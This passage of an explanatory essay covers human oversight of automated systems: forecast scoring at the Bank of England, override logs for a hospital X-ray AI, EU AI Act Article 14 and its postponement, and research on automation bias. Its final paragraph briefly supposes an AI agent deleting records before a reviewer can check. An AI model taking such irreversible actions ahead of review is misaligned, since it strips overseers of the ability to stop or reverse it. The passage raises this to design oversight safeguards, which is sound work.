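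The Bank's comparison cannot isolate the value of judgement, because the published forecast also uses models that the hands-free run leaves out. Abiry and colleagues say the Bank intends to record and evaluate its judgements more systematically. A hospital that stores the doctor's first estimate and her reasons from the start will avoid the problem of separating her judgement from other influences.

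Staff also have to decide which version of the outcome to use, because statisticians revise economic growth figures for years. They normally use the figure published 13 quarters after the period being forecast, or the latest one if that is not yet available. For growth forecasts made since August 2021 for the year in progress, the Bank of England gives a typical error of 0.5 percentage points against the first published data and 1.4 against the revised data. A hospital should likewise decide, before it scores anyone, whether to use the diagnosis at discharge or one that a specialist makes months later.

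Some errors come from events that nobody could have known about. The Bank's August 2021 forecast for inflation in late 2022 was 8.2 percentage points too low. Staff reran the main model with the actual paths of energy prices, world prices, interest rates and other inputs that the forecast had taken as given. Surprises in these inputs accounted for 5.7 of the 8.2 points, including 3.9 from energy. The split depends on the model, as Abiry and colleagues acknowledge, and the remaining 2.5 points may include more bad luck as well as mistakes. In the hospital, if a patient catches pneumonia the day after the X-ray, reviewers should not count this as an error by the doctor or the program.

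Bank staff test for bias by checking whether the average forecast error differs from zero, and they repeat the test over rolling four-year periods. The Bank's forecasts of wage growth one and two years ahead were too high before the pandemic and too low after it. A single average over the whole period would have hidden much of this, because the errors partly cancel. Testing many periods produces more false alarms, so staff use a version of the test that requires stronger evidence.

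Another of the Bank's tests asks whether forecasters change their minds by the right amount. A hospital could apply it to the difference between the doctor's first estimate $q_1$ and her final one $q_2$:

$$y-q_2=\alpha+\beta\,(q_2-q_1)+\text{error},$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise. If $\beta$ is positive, she tends to move too little after seeing the program's answer, and if it is negative, she moves too far. For the Bank's inflation forecasts, Abiry and colleagues found no clear sign of either, although they had at most 42 forecasts at each horizon. In a related test on unemployment, earlier revisions predicted the final one, which suggests that forecasters absorbed news too gradually. Two simple statistical models failed the same test, so human caution may not be the only cause.

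The Bank has already acted on some of its errors. After inflation and wages repeatedly exceeded the forecasts, its policy committee began to add an allowance for persistent inflation, which reduced the errors on average. Staff have also changed how their models treat energy prices and their assumptions about how quickly interest rates affect the economy. The first full evaluation report appeared only in January 2026, so it is too early to tell whether regular scoring leads to better forecasts. Bank employees did the scoring, but they published their code so outsiders can check it.

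### Changing the threshold and the doctor's freedom

The hospital can replace the 5% error rate it assumed in its cost rule with the doctor's error rate from the log, then adjust the 93% threshold to match. If her error rate is high only on children's X-rays, the hospital should change the threshold for those X-rays or send them to another doctor.

Whether a doctor can override the AI on her own can depend on her reason. In the example of 200 reversals, the hospital could let her override it immediately if she relies on a fact from the patient's history, but ask a second doctor to read the image if she only interprets it differently. The second doctor should not see her answer or the AI's before reading the image.

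The hospital then needs to test the new rule on new patients. It chose the rule because it fitted the old cases well, so the rule will probably perform less well on new ones. In a stronger test, the hospital would randomly assign doctors to the old or new rule for several months and compare total losses, including the cost of reviews. The log alone can't show which rule is better because it has selective labels, meaning that it contains nothing about outputs that nobody reviewed unless the hospital also audits a random sample.

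### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly and notice when something goes wrong. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

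Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which it defines as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. But it does not require anyone to record a first estimate or measure whether overrides improve decisions, so a company could satisfy its wording without knowing whether its reviewers do more good than harm.

The strictest check applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. As with two AI models, the second check catches fewer errors if both people tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both saw the system's answer beforehand.

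Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
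- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which would usually include an X-ray program

Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The Omnibus also relaxed a separate training duty, so organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

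### Can people do what oversight rules ask of them?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed about 40 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask. He also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency or the seller blame the person overseeing it.

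Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports their plan for human oversight. The public would then review this justification, and an agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

Much of the evidence on overrides supports his first objection, including the findings that the radiologists gained nothing from a better AI system and that the judges mostly did worse than the algorithm. In the warning experiment with city photographs, people who knew that the system's confidence was wrong were hardly more accurate, which suggests that awareness of a system's faults is not enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism of Article 14, arguing that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce and that the law's focus on providers neglects other causes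 of the bias, such as the setting in which people use a system. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many X-rays a hospital requires a doctor to read in an hour.

One reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee depends on their circumstances. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, for example, could compare a faulty score with the call and the original records. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. On this view, an oversight policy may fail because the organisation did not provide these conditions, rather than because nobody could have done the job.

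That reply weakens Green's general claim about human ability, but his practical demand still applies. An agency must show that its own reviewers have what they need and use it well. A scored override log would provide some of that evidence. If the log shows that overrides do harm, the agency would need to change the review process or stop using it to justify the algorithm.

### Time and authority

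Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. A doctor with 240 X-rays to review in eight hours has two minutes for each if she takes no breaks. If checking a patient's history takes four minutes, she can't use the information that made her most valuable in the example of 200 reversals.

People also find it harder to notice a system's errors while doing other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their participants operated a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very well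 in both conditions. A reviewer who also answers the phone may therefore miss errors she would otherwise catch, especially if the system has always seemed dependable.

A hospital can use its log to look for signs of this, but comparing quick reviews with slow ones would be misleading because difficult cases take longer. It would learn more by randomly varying how many cases a doctor receives per hour and comparing her error rates.

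Reviewers may also hesitate to use their power to override. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch reports in *Automating Society* (2019) that they questioned fewer than one in a hundred decisions. It attributes this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief that the algorithm was objective. These reasons suggest that many clerks were not really checking the results, so the low override rate is not good evidence that the algorithm was nearly always right.

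The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* says that Article 26 of the Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. To give a reviewer that authority in practice, an organisation can let her stop an action without a supervisor's approval and protect her from blame if a reasonable stop proves unnecessary. If she needs approval to stop an action but not to allow it, she has a reason to let doubtful actions through.

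The system also has to give the reviewer time to check a proposed action before carrying it out. If an AI agent deletes records 30 seconds after proposing to, and she needs two minutes to check, she can't reverse the decision unless there is a backup. An organisation can test this by running drills that insert a known error into a harmless copy of the system. It should record whether the reviewer notices the error, whether she stops the action, and how much the agent does before it halts.
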